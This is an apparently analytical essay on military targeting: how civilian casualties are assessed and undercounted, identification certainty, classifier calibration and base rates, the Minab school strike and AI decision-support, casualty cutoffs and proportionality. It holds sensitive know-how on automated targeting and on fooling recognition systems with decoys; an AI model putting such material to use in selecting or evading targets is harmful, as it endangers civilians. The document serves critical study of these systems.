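After a strike, intelligence staff first check whether it worked. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019), they assess the damage to the target, initially often from a single source, and then whether the target can still function. Other staff judge how the munition performed. A separate collateral damage assessment covers civilians and their property. McNerney and colleagues note that this assessment was optional until 2019.

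Staff assess allegations of civilian casualties in a separate process. They look for a strike at the reported time and place, gather video and logs, and decide whether it is "more likely than not" that the strike harmed civilians. The logs can be unreliable because they are sometimes typed by hand, and, more fundamentally, video can't show bodies beneath a collapsed roof. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of cases in Afghanistan in 2010 in which investigators on the ground had found civilian casualties. Aerial video had missed them in 19 of 21 cases.

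The military is much more likely to miss civilian deaths in some strikes than in others. A 2018 review for the Joint Chiefs examined 191 credible incidents in the campaign against ISIS, and military sources helped identify all but 23. Yet outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that the military is good at noticing one or two people hit on a road, but worse at detecting deaths inside buildings, where a single strike can kill dozens.

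Staff often rejected allegations because no bodies were visible. McNerney and colleagues found that this raised the standard of proof in practice above "more likely than not". After a strike on a school near Raqqa in March 2017, for example, the military rejected reports of civilian deaths until Human Rights Watch supplied evidence from interviews on the ground. In a strike in Mosul that killed 16 civilians, the footage after impact lasted 82 seconds, and officials took more than three years to acknowledge the deaths.

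Site visits and interviews would help, but investigators visited the strike site in only one of Khan's 1,311 cases and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. Central Command's spokesman said that hostile territory can make this impossible. The Dutch inquiry into the University of Mosul strike included both a site visit and interviews, years later. In March 2026 the Dutch defence ministry accepted responsibility for the seven deaths, though Central Command still classes the allegation as "non-credible".

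### What a model would learn from these records

Suppose engineers train a model on past strikes and their recorded outcomes to predict whether a strike will kill civilians. Suppose also that reviewers of those past strikes noticed nearly all the deaths in the open but few of those inside buildings.

| Type of target | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Strikes recorded as having done so |
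|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the open | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| Building | 100 | 20 | 2 |

The model would learn a risk of 9% for vehicles and 2% for buildings, when the true figures are 10% and 20%. It would understate both risks and rank buildings as safer than vehicles when they are twice as dangerous. Multiplying every prediction by the same correction factor would leave that ranking unchanged. Testing the model on other records from the archive wouldn't reveal the problem, because those records have the same gap.

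The label "non-credible" could make this worse, because it often means that staff had too little information to decide. If engineers code those cases as strikes with no casualties, missing information will count as evidence of safety in the model.

A system that used these predictions to choose targets would favour buildings, and most of the resulting deaths would again go unrecorded. Retraining on the new records would then seem to confirm the choice. Lewis and Goodman describe a similar "vicious cycle" among people, in which low counts after strikes lead to low expectations before the next ones. They also suggest using machine learning to improve the estimates, which could work only if the outcome data came from a source other than the same cameras.

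### Is the method conservative, and does anyone check?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call collateral damage estimation conservative, and they have revised it repeatedly. But in the worst cases described here, either planners believed that no civilians were at risk, or the harm came from something the method excludes. If planners enter zero for the number of people in a building, the casualty estimate is zero no matter how cautious the casualty factor is.

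The available data are not enough to tell whether estimates are too low or too high when the population figures are right and there are no secondary explosions. Lewis and Goodman say that a proper check might find they are too high, which could give commanders more freedom to act.

Revising the estimation method doesn't test its accuracy. A 2010 study for the Joint Staff called for validating the estimates against real outcomes, and Lewis and Goodman repeated the call in 2018. In January 2021, Lewis told Defense Daily that this still hadn't happened, because nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for it and it had no dedicated resources. The Pentagon had also released nothing on how well its estimation software worked.

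Since 2019, a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction has required staff to compare each strike with its estimate, which is an improvement. But the database entry records only whether there was collateral damage, the level of the estimate and a free-text comment. It has no separate fields for predicted and actual casualties, so anyone testing the method would have to find both numbers in other records. Commands also send strike data to a technical group, which uses it to validate weapons manuals, analyse how munitions performed and train users. The instruction does not list checking casualty estimates among those uses. If the armed forces have made a systematic comparison since 2019, it does not seem to be public, and the US government has since removed many of the teams that worked on civilian harm.

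## How certain must an attacker be about what the target is?

A casualty estimate counts the civilians near a target, but not the people staff believe are the target. If staff mistake an aid worker's car for a car bomb, the estimate omits the driver, so a limit on civilian casualties does not protect the driver. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that such mistakes cause most incidents of collateral damage.

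### Positive identification

Armed forces try to prevent these mistakes by requiring positive identification, a set level of certainty that what they are about to attack is a lawful target. In NATO doctrine, it means "reasonable certainty" that a specific person or object is a valid military objective (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). American troops in Iraq in 2003 carried a card with a similar definition. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, each US combatant command sets its own procedures and requirements, so the evidence needed for a strike can vary between theatres.

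"Near certainty" is a stricter standard that comes from policy. In 2013, President Obama issued guidance on strikes against terrorism suspects outside areas of active hostilities. It required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians. Later administrations have loosened and tightened these rules.

Meeting the formal requirement doesn't guarantee that a target is lawful. Sari cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who notes that a single intelligence source can sometimes be enough for positive identification without showing the target's legal status. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) describes an operation against a group of vehicles in which personnel looked for weapons, "military aged males" and movements they could call tactical. Holder argues that they were so good at satisfying these requirements that they failed to examine the scene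 in any other way.

### The presumption of civilian status

Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar rule covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The treaty does not define how much doubt triggers either rule. The Red Cross commentary says that planners must seek more information if they have even slight doubt, but many lawyers call this unrealistic because wartime intelligence is rarely complete.

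National standards vary. According to Sari, Britain presumes that a target is civilian only when the doubt is "substantial", while Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation.

The United States changed its position on the presumption of civilian status in July 2023. Earlier editions of the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any such presumption. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This settles what to do when there is no information, but not how much information is enough to overcome the presumption.

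None of these standards has an official percentage. Norway's comes closest, since people usually understand "more likely than not" as anything above 50%. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistaken attack would do.

How certain an attacker must be depends on how much worse it is to attack the wrong target than to let a real one escape. If a commander considers it nine times as bad, attacking makes sense only if the chance that the target is real exceeds 90%. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold falls to 80%. An engineer who writes a single threshold into a weapon has in effect chosen the same ratio for every situation the weapon will encounter.

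### Certainty in Kabul

People can also be certain about a target and still be wrong. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they expected Islamic State to use in another attack. They followed one for about eight hours. It stopped at a place that analysts linked to the group, and men loaded it with containers that the analysts took for explosives.

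The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers probably held water. A drone fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of Ahmadi's home, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The military first defended the strike, partly by arguing that a secondary explosion pointed to a bomb. It later concluded that a propane tank was a more likely cause.

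General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, said the team had honestly believed it was preventing an attack. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law of war but blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch.

More surveillance did not correct the first mistake because the team interpreted each new observation in light of what it already believed. Voss (2025) warns in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that weak analysis can lead to wrong conclusions about how certain an identification is.

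### When the duty to verify ends

In planned NATO operations, the targeting cell narrows a pool of possible targets in stages. Political leaders first decide which kinds of target are eligible, and staff then filter the candidates by intelligence quality, legality and priority. Just before the attack, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the approved list.

Sari argues that target selection is this whole process rather than a single choice. Software already helps at every stage. For example, the Pentagon's Project Maven detects objects in drone video and satellite images, and Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks phone and location data. But no existing system carries out the entire process.

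The legal duty to verify a target is also spread across these stages. Sari divides it into four tasks:

- gathering information;
- assessing how reliable it is;
- deciding whether the target is legally a military objective;
- confirming that the person or object the weapon will hit is the one that this decision covers.

Before launching an autonomous weapon, an operator can decide that enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class. The operator can't yet know whether an object the weapon detects an hour later is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after launch and that the weapon must carry out part of it.

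How much of the identification the machine does depends on the weapon. The Harpy compares radar signals with a library of known enemy systems, so it confirms a target by the same feature that defines the target category. Sari contrasts it with a scenario based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets from camera images. In the scenario, the bomb searches an area for several types of vehicle, chooses among those it finds and tracks one until impact. Its model uses learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so the result depends on how good those proxies are.

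The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), by contrast, holds that people must make the legal determinations, and must therefore assess every possible strike when they activate the weapon, for the whole area and period in which it will operate. Sari objects that nobody can verify a specific target before there is one. If people had to verify targets themselves, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept.

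The ICRC proposes restricting the types of target, the area and the duration tightly enough to make an advance assessment realistic. That could work for radars in an empty desert, but it is less convincing the busier the area is or the longer the weapon stays in the air.

Sari argues that a machine may perform parts of the duty to verify targets if it meets the legal standard for people, but that people must take part, other things being equal, if they could feasibly verify the target with more confidence. Designers can program a weapon to pass the information to a person or break off the attack when it meets a situation it can't assess. Sari also argues that a system applies the presumption of civilian status if it holds fire whenever its confidence is below a set level. That is true only if its confidence reliably indicates whether the target is lawful.

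### What a confidence score means

An image classifier typically gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for each of its categories. A score of 0.95 for "rocket launcher" can be read as a 95% chance that the object is one only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the objects with that score are rocket launchers. Neural networks often give scores that are too high, so engineers have to check calibration separately and correct it.

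Calibration can also fail when conditions change. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program trained to recognise a missile from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence stayed at about 90%, so a rule requiring 85% confidence would not have stopped it.

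An enemy can deliberately make a system misidentify targets. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, recounts a test in which engineers spent days training a system to detect walking Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. Decoys can cause the opposite error by making a harmless object look like a target. If a decoy stands next to a house, an attack on it may harm the people inside.

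Even a perfectly calibrated score usually covers less than the law requires an attacker to establish. An object correctly identified as a tank may be a museum piece, and a correctly identified soldier may be surrendering. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in Barisha, Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was in it.

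### Why most alerts can be wrong

When targets are rare, most of a system's alerts can also be wrong even if its error rates are low. For example, suppose a system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. If it detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects, it produces 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so only about a third of its alerts are correct.

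The same system is 98% accurate by the most common measure, because it classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

The share of correct alerts depends on how common targets are, even if the system's error rates stay the same:

| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
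| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 200 | about 5% |

Engineers often test classifiers on images that include many examples of each category. Suppose half the test images show targets and 98% of a classifier's alerts are right. The classifier would seem to satisfy a rule requiring 95% certainty. In a town where one object in a hundred is a target, the same software would fail the same rule, because about two-thirds of its alerts would be wrong.

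To make 95% of the alerts in that town right without missing more targets, engineers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 2% to about 0.05%. They can reduce it by raising the threshold, but then the system will miss more targets. A second check also helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. With such a second sensor that had the same error rates, about 90 targets and only four other objects would pass both checks. Another frame from the same camera is not an independent check, because a water truck that looks like a rocket launcher in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

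The same arithmetic applies to people searching for rare targets, but they can look for other kinds of evidence before anyone fires. Mistakes matter less when software looks for civilians instead of targets. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes using object recognition to alert forces to people who have entered the area around a target. A false alarm might delay or prevent a lawful strike, but it wouldn't make anyone a target.

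### Published accuracy figures

Few figures for military recognition systems are public. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven software. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to around 30%. These numbers are nearly three years old, and current systems are probably better.

A commander also can't tell from a single percentage what share of a system's alerts are right. That requires knowing the share of real targets the system detects, the share of other objects it wrongly flags, and roughly how common targets are in the area. The published Maven figures don't include all three.

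Strike records do not provide the missing information either. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms have assisted in Iraq and Syria since December 2017 is still classified. Shabibi found no evidence that the software's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article relaying a Bloomberg investigation.

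The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg reports that by 2018 a satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings.

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so public accounts of them come from officials speaking to journalists. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike and that the cause was probably an intelligence error. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the attack, the administration had still not directly accepted blame. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months.

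In Bloomberg's account, as Erfan relays it, investigators found that US databases still listed the compound as a military site. They also found that one analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a similar finding from the Los Angeles Times that a note was missed and systems did not share data. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, reducing Central Command's team from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the site.

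Investigators also criticised overreliance on AI, specifically Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds and helps staff prepare target lists. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut hours of preparation to minutes. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave no warning about the school.

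None of this shows that an algorithm selected the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said people were at fault. It adds that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a known, fixed site. Maven's involvement is by itself weak evidence that an algorithm chose the target, because the platform supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

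Accounts also differ on the role that Claude, Anthropic's language model, played in Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Neither account establishes that Claude proposed the school.

The best-supported explanation is that an old human error remained in a database and that software helped staff act on it faster. Some staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the target had been checked, although Maven wasn't doing that check. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

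Requiring a person to approve each target might not have helped, because the approver could have been reading the same outdated file. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies. Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These checks could catch a similar error if they compare the target file with recent imagery or public records, which in this case included the school's own website. They would miss a note like the analyst's from 2019 if it were in a system Maven could not read.

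## How do commanders judge proportionality, and do they agree?

After staff identify a target and estimate the casualties, the commander must decide, without a formula, whether the expected harm would be excessive. Gillard (2018), writing for the British think tank Chatham House, calls the essence of the proportionality rule uncontroversial. Disagreements are mostly about how to apply it to a particular strike.

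### The legal test

The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I gives commanders some discretion in judging what harm is "expected", what military advantage is "concrete and direct", and whether the harm is "excessive" relative to that advantage.

The harm and the advantage are both predictions, so lawyers judge a commander by the information available at the time. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, an article from the Washington think tank JINSA, argues that criticism must focus on the decision to attack, not its outcome. More than 100 civilians died in the 2017 airstrike in Mosul, but their deaths alone did not make it disproportionate, because the commander did not know they were there. Conversely, a commander who expects 50 deaths for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the building turns out to be empty.

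Chapa's *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (2024) calls these two ways of judging "evidence-relative" and "fact-relative", terms from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Chapa argues that armed forces have a moral duty to bring the two closer together by improving commanders' predictions. Without that duty, a force could excuse a great deal by staying ignorant.

Engineers therefore could not train a model to identify proportionate strikes using only a record of how many people each strike killed, even if that record were complete.

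A "concrete and direct" military advantage can't be speculative, but it doesn't have to be immediate or local. *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (Lieber Institute at West Point, 2025) gives the example of a commander who destroys a bridge and may count the food and ammunition that no longer reach the enemy's front line. A commander may also value one airstrike as part of a larger operation. The advantage of a single strike can therefore look larger when a commander takes more of the war into account.

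The treaty does not define "excessive". Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, takes the rule to mean that the harm must not exceed the gain. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt, quoted in the Lieber Institute article, writes that the rule "is not a balancing test nor a scale resting at equilibrium". On Schmitt's reading, harm that slightly outweighs the advantage is not necessarily excessive. An engineer who wrote the rule as "gain minus harm must be positive" would be adopting Winter's reading, probably without realizing it.

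Lawyers judge a commander's decision by comparing it with what a reasonable commander would have decided. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes a reasonable commander as a trained and competent one acting in good faith under similar conditions. The standard excludes absurd decisions, but two reasonable commanders can still reach opposite ones. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, writes that they often weigh the considerations differently even when the facts are relatively clear, and that the law clearly favors flexibility over consistency. A critic writing in JURIST (*Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule*, 2025) asks who then decides what is proportionate, and whether such a vague rule has any humanitarian value.

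### Lives and advantage have no common unit

Staff count expected casualties in people, but military advantage has no unit because it may consist of time gained, a supply route cut or soldiers kept alive. Its size also depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

The Lieber Institute article illustrates this with two invented battles. In the first, an enemy tank on a hilltop beside civilian homes is holding up an advancing battalion of about 1,000 soldiers. Destroying the tank would let the battalion advance, so the strike may be proportionate even though it would kill or injure people in the homes. In the second, the battalion is defending a town from hidden positions around its edge, and a tank approaches slowly. The tank is unlikely to pin down a force spread over such a large area, so destroying it would bring less military advantage, and the same civilian harm may be excessive. A weapon's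 camera could record the same tank and houses in both battles.

The comparison can also change in seconds. In another example from the article, a task force is about to strike an enemy leader on a rural road when the leader stops to pick up a hitchhiker. The expected number of civilian casualties rises from zero to one, and the commander must judge proportionality again.

One reply is that people often compare things without a common unit, for instance when they choose between a better-paid job and a shorter commute. Winter argues that soldiers always reach a judgment on proportionality, although a subjective one. To weigh the harms and gains of war, Winter would adapt the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's method of adding up pleasures and pains. States could even use the adapted method to hold machines to a higher standard than the law now requires.

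This answers the claim that the comparison is impossible, but it doesn't give the exchange rate between harm and gain. Bentham's sum requires every entry to be in the same unit, and Winter leaves it to policymakers, officers and programmers to produce the algorithms. A commander can choose without stating a rate, and two choices by the same commander may imply different rates, but a program that adds up harm and gain needs the rate before launch.

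### What the casualty cutoff decides

The casualty cutoff determines who must approve a strike, not how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Suppose the cutoff is 15 expected civilian deaths. A local commander may decide whether to strike an empty lorry when the strike would kill an expected 10 civilians, but should refuse because 10 deaths are almost certainly excessive for a lorry. A strike that would kill an expected 20 civilians but stop rockets about to hit a crowded town needs approval from someone more senior, and it may well be lawful.

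The cutoff gets both cases wrong as a test of proportionality because it counts only casualties. A force can set higher cutoffs for more important targets, as the United States did, but each cutoff still applies to a whole class of strikes.

### American cutoffs from 2001 to 2018

The American numbers began with a cancelled strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who had headed the Predator operations cell, told Defense Daily that a Predator drone found Omar on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A lawyer at Central Command stopped the strike because nobody could prove who the four people around Omar were. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and American forces never caught him.

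Several months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. In Gersten's account, the purpose was to settle arguments with lawyers and other "second guessers". If the limit was six civilians and four were present, the commander could go ahead and tell the lawyer to stand down. By this account, the number's inventors wanted it to settle whether a strike is proportionate, which it legally cannot do.

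For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the limit was 30. By 2011 such limits had become the formal non-combatant casualty cutoff value. This value was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. It was higher for important targets. Gersten recalled a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

Even with a cutoff of zero, a commander could seek approval for a strike that might kill civilians. Depending on the expected number of deaths, the request could go to the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defense secretary or the president. In 2015 and 2016, during the campaign against ISIS, Gersten sometimes called General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to go up to 14 or 15. By Gersten's account, Austin agreed "100 times out of 100".

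If that is literally true, the referral never stopped one of these strikes. It may still have had an effect, because officers who have to wake a general probably don't call about weak cases. One officer's memory can't show how many strikes officers decided not to request.

A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the department dropped cutoffs in 2018 because it had not found them "to be either effective or useful".

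### Arguments over having a number

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended cutoffs in the same article as a "forcing mechanism". She argued that without a number or something like it, nothing makes commanders discuss, before they enter a new theatre, how much civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, said aircrews are too far from the people below and need a check of this kind. He also said there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs lead to better outcomes for civilians. That evidence is hard to interpret because the rules loosened at about the time the campaign against ISIS moved into the dense streets of west Mosul, and that move would have raised the death toll under any cutoff.

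Critics of the cutoff disagree about what is wrong with it. David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, said that a cutoff of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and backfires by prolonging the war, which gives a group like ISIS more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion and later advised PAX, said a cutoff has little use if nobody can trust the estimates. His team had relied on historical census figures for Iraq. Gersten, who had used cutoffs himself, thought cutoffs could not allow for the confusion and speed of combat.

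Dorsey objects to quantification more generally, arguing that the law requires a fresh judgment for each attack and that a cutoff turns part of that judgment into a fixed benchmark, which commanders may rubber-stamp. Military lawyers told Dorsey that proportionality decisions are meant to be difficult because of what is at stake.

Decision-support systems could make this worse. Commanders may stay close to the first number they see (anchoring). If software first estimates 5 casualties and new information points to 20, a commander may settle on 10. Commanders may also trust a machine's recommendations too much (automation bias), and those who regularly follow them may lose the skill of judging for themselves. Dorsey accepts that these tools can help protect civilians, but warns that their speed and scale could spread the habit of treating a legal judgment as a calculation.

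Dorsey's paper argues from other research and does not measure how commanders decide with and without a cutoff. Gersten's story of the conference supports the paper on one point, since the officers there apparently wanted a number so they could end the discussion, whereas Holewinski wants one to start a discussion. The same cutoff could have either effect, depending on whether a commander still has to explain why a strike is worth the expected deaths when they fall below the cutoff.

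### The 200-metre rule in the Gotovina case

Judges have also tried to use a number in place of a judgment. In August 1995, Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns during an offensive against Serb-held territory. Gotovina was tried at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. According to the tribunal's appeal judgment (ICTY, 2012), the trial judges accepted that gunners had aimed at a legitimate target if the shell landed within 200 metres of it, and treated shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. Largely on this basis, they found that Croatian leaders had used unlawful shelling to drive out Serb civilians and sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

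The case was mainly about distinction, not proportionality, but the judges could not observe what the gunners had been aiming at, so they used the distance as a proxy.

No witness had proposed the 200-metre limit. In *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, Voudouri's collection of extracts for teaching, two witnesses gave margins of error between 18 and 75 metres for certain guns, while a third considered 400 metres acceptable for a first shot. The defence argued that only 13 of the identified impacts would fall outside a 400-metre margin. The prosecution replied that 200 metres was generous to Gotovina and that some shells had landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified target. Twelve military experts also intervened, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. They called the limit "inconsistent with operational reality" and said that, even by the trial court's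 findings, only 4% of the shells had missed military targets.

The ICTY announced that the appeal judges had unanimously rejected the standard. International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* quotes their finding that the margin "was not linked to any evidence". The judges split three to two over the consequences. The majority overturned the convictions because there was no reliable margin of error and the gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles, so even the most distant impacts left reasonable doubt.

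The judges objected that nobody had explained the 200-metre margin. A better-supported margin would have to vary with the gun, the range and the weather. Any fixed margin would also be easy to abuse. Under the 200-metre rule, a crew could deliberately shell a house 150 metres from a barracks, and the court would assume the crew had aimed at the barracks.

### Experiments on agreement

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts agree about proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Participants read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

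The researchers tested whether experts gave similar answers, responded to relevant facts and resisted bias. Unlike the lay participants, academics and officers were good at responding to relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group reached reasonable agreement on the answers. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said they had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of civilian casualties, "but they couldn't".

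The Israel Democracy Institute reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did when answering hypothetical questions. Their answers don't show how either army behaves in war, and without an agreed standard they can't show which group was right.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, a separate experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, also found that their judgments about targeted killings responded to relevant facts. Experts seem to know which facts should change a judgment and in which direction, even if they disagree about what the final judgment should be.

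Some of the disagreement may come from how the surveys are written. Three military law scholars, Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen, complained that the scenarios in another survey on collateral damage lacked context, and the survey's author replied in Just Security. If a scenario leaves out how the wider battle is going, each reader has to guess, and different guesses lead to different answers. Officers with the same full target file might agree more. Bohrer's view that commanders differ even when the facts are clear suggests that some disagreement would remain, but an experiment with complete files would be a better test.

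More recent research points to political ideology as a source of disagreement that extra facts wouldn't remove. Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, reports on six studies by Julia Elad-Strenger, Daniel Statman and Thomas Kessler with thousands of Israeli and American participants. In most of them, a country fighting in self-defence was about to strike an enemy headquarters in a populated area, and participants gave the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. Right-leaning participants gave much higher numbers than left-leaning ones, even when the countries were fictional. Telling participants what their own political group thought did not change their answers. The participants were members of the public giving moral opinions, so the gap could be smaller among trained officers applying the law.

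Researchers have drawn different lessons from the 2020 results. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes that the law should focus on the steps a force takes before an attack and how it investigates afterwards. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, expresses serious doubt that experts can offer practical guidance and proposes looking at the rule through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. A program could check some of the steps Cohen describes, but it is hard to see how virtue ethics would apply to a weapon.

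### What a model would learn from commanders

Disagreement among commanders complicates training a model on their decisions. Suppose engineers ask five commanders how many civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a particular depot, and the answers are 0, 2, 5, 10 and 50. If the next strike file describes an identical depot with 8 expected civilian deaths, three of the commanders would reject the strike and two would accept it.

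| How engineers combine the answers | Limit | Strike with 8 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.4 | Approve |
| Middle answer | 5 | Refuse |
| Strictest answer | 0 | Refuse |

Three of the five commanders would refuse this strike, but a model trained on the average of their answers would approve it because one commander answered 50. Whether the strike goes ahead therefore depends on which commanders are asked and how their answers are combined in the training data.

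More data would not solve this. If 60% of commanders would approve a certain kind of strike, a well-trained model will learn that figure accurately. But the figure is the chance that a commander would approve the strike, not the chance that the strike is lawful.

High agreement with experts can also be misleading. *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making* (Reed, Petty and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 86 experts, 51 with a military background and 35 from the humanities and related fields. Each expert compared two courses of action in six invented scenarios. In one scenario, a ground assault to retake a village would cause about 700 civilian casualties, while an air strike on an enemy base would cause 5,000 casualties, nearly all enemy soldiers, and risk escalating the war.

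The experts disagreed with one another more often than they agreed. The researchers then built a model that scored each action by how badly it violated four principles, and adjusted each principle's weight to match the experts as closely as possible. The model agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other. Avoiding harm to civilians received a weight of 1.00, necessity 0.65, proportionality 0.25 and the prospect of success zero. Proportionality here meant not doing far more damage than the enemy's aggression had done, which differs from the legal rule.

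That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by giving the majority answer. If experts split 60 to 40 on a question, two of them chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, while the majority answer will match 60% of them. Reed and colleagues also tested the model on the same six scenarios they had used to set its weights, so the result doesn't show how well it would perform on new ones.

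De Wijze and colleagues found that officers respond to the relevant facts, so a model might still learn from their decisions that ten expected deaths are worse than five, or that a missile launcher matters more than a lorry. It could then often identify the worse of two plans. To reject both, it would also need a standard for how much harm is too much, and the officers did not agree on one.

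## Which parts of the procedure can be written into a machine?

A machine could take over some steps of the targeting procedure. Measuring the distance from an aimpoint to a school is a calculation. So is estimating how many people in a block of flats would be hurt, but it relies on a figure for how many are at home, which may be badly wrong. Deciding whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive takes judgment, because there is no agreed method for working it out.

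| Part of the procedure | Kind of task | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike lookup | Calculation | An up-to-date list, and any decision to remove a place from it |
| Hazard geometry | Calculation | The aimpoint and the radius for the weapon |
| Casualty arithmetic | Calculation on doubtful inputs | The number of people in each building |
| Identification | Calculation on doubtful inputs; judgment if it depends on intentions | The target categories and the required certainty |
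| Dual-use status | Judgment | Whether the enemy is using the place, and for what |
| Military advantage | Judgment | What the strike would contribute to the plan |
| Excessiveness | Judgment | How much harm that contribution can justify |
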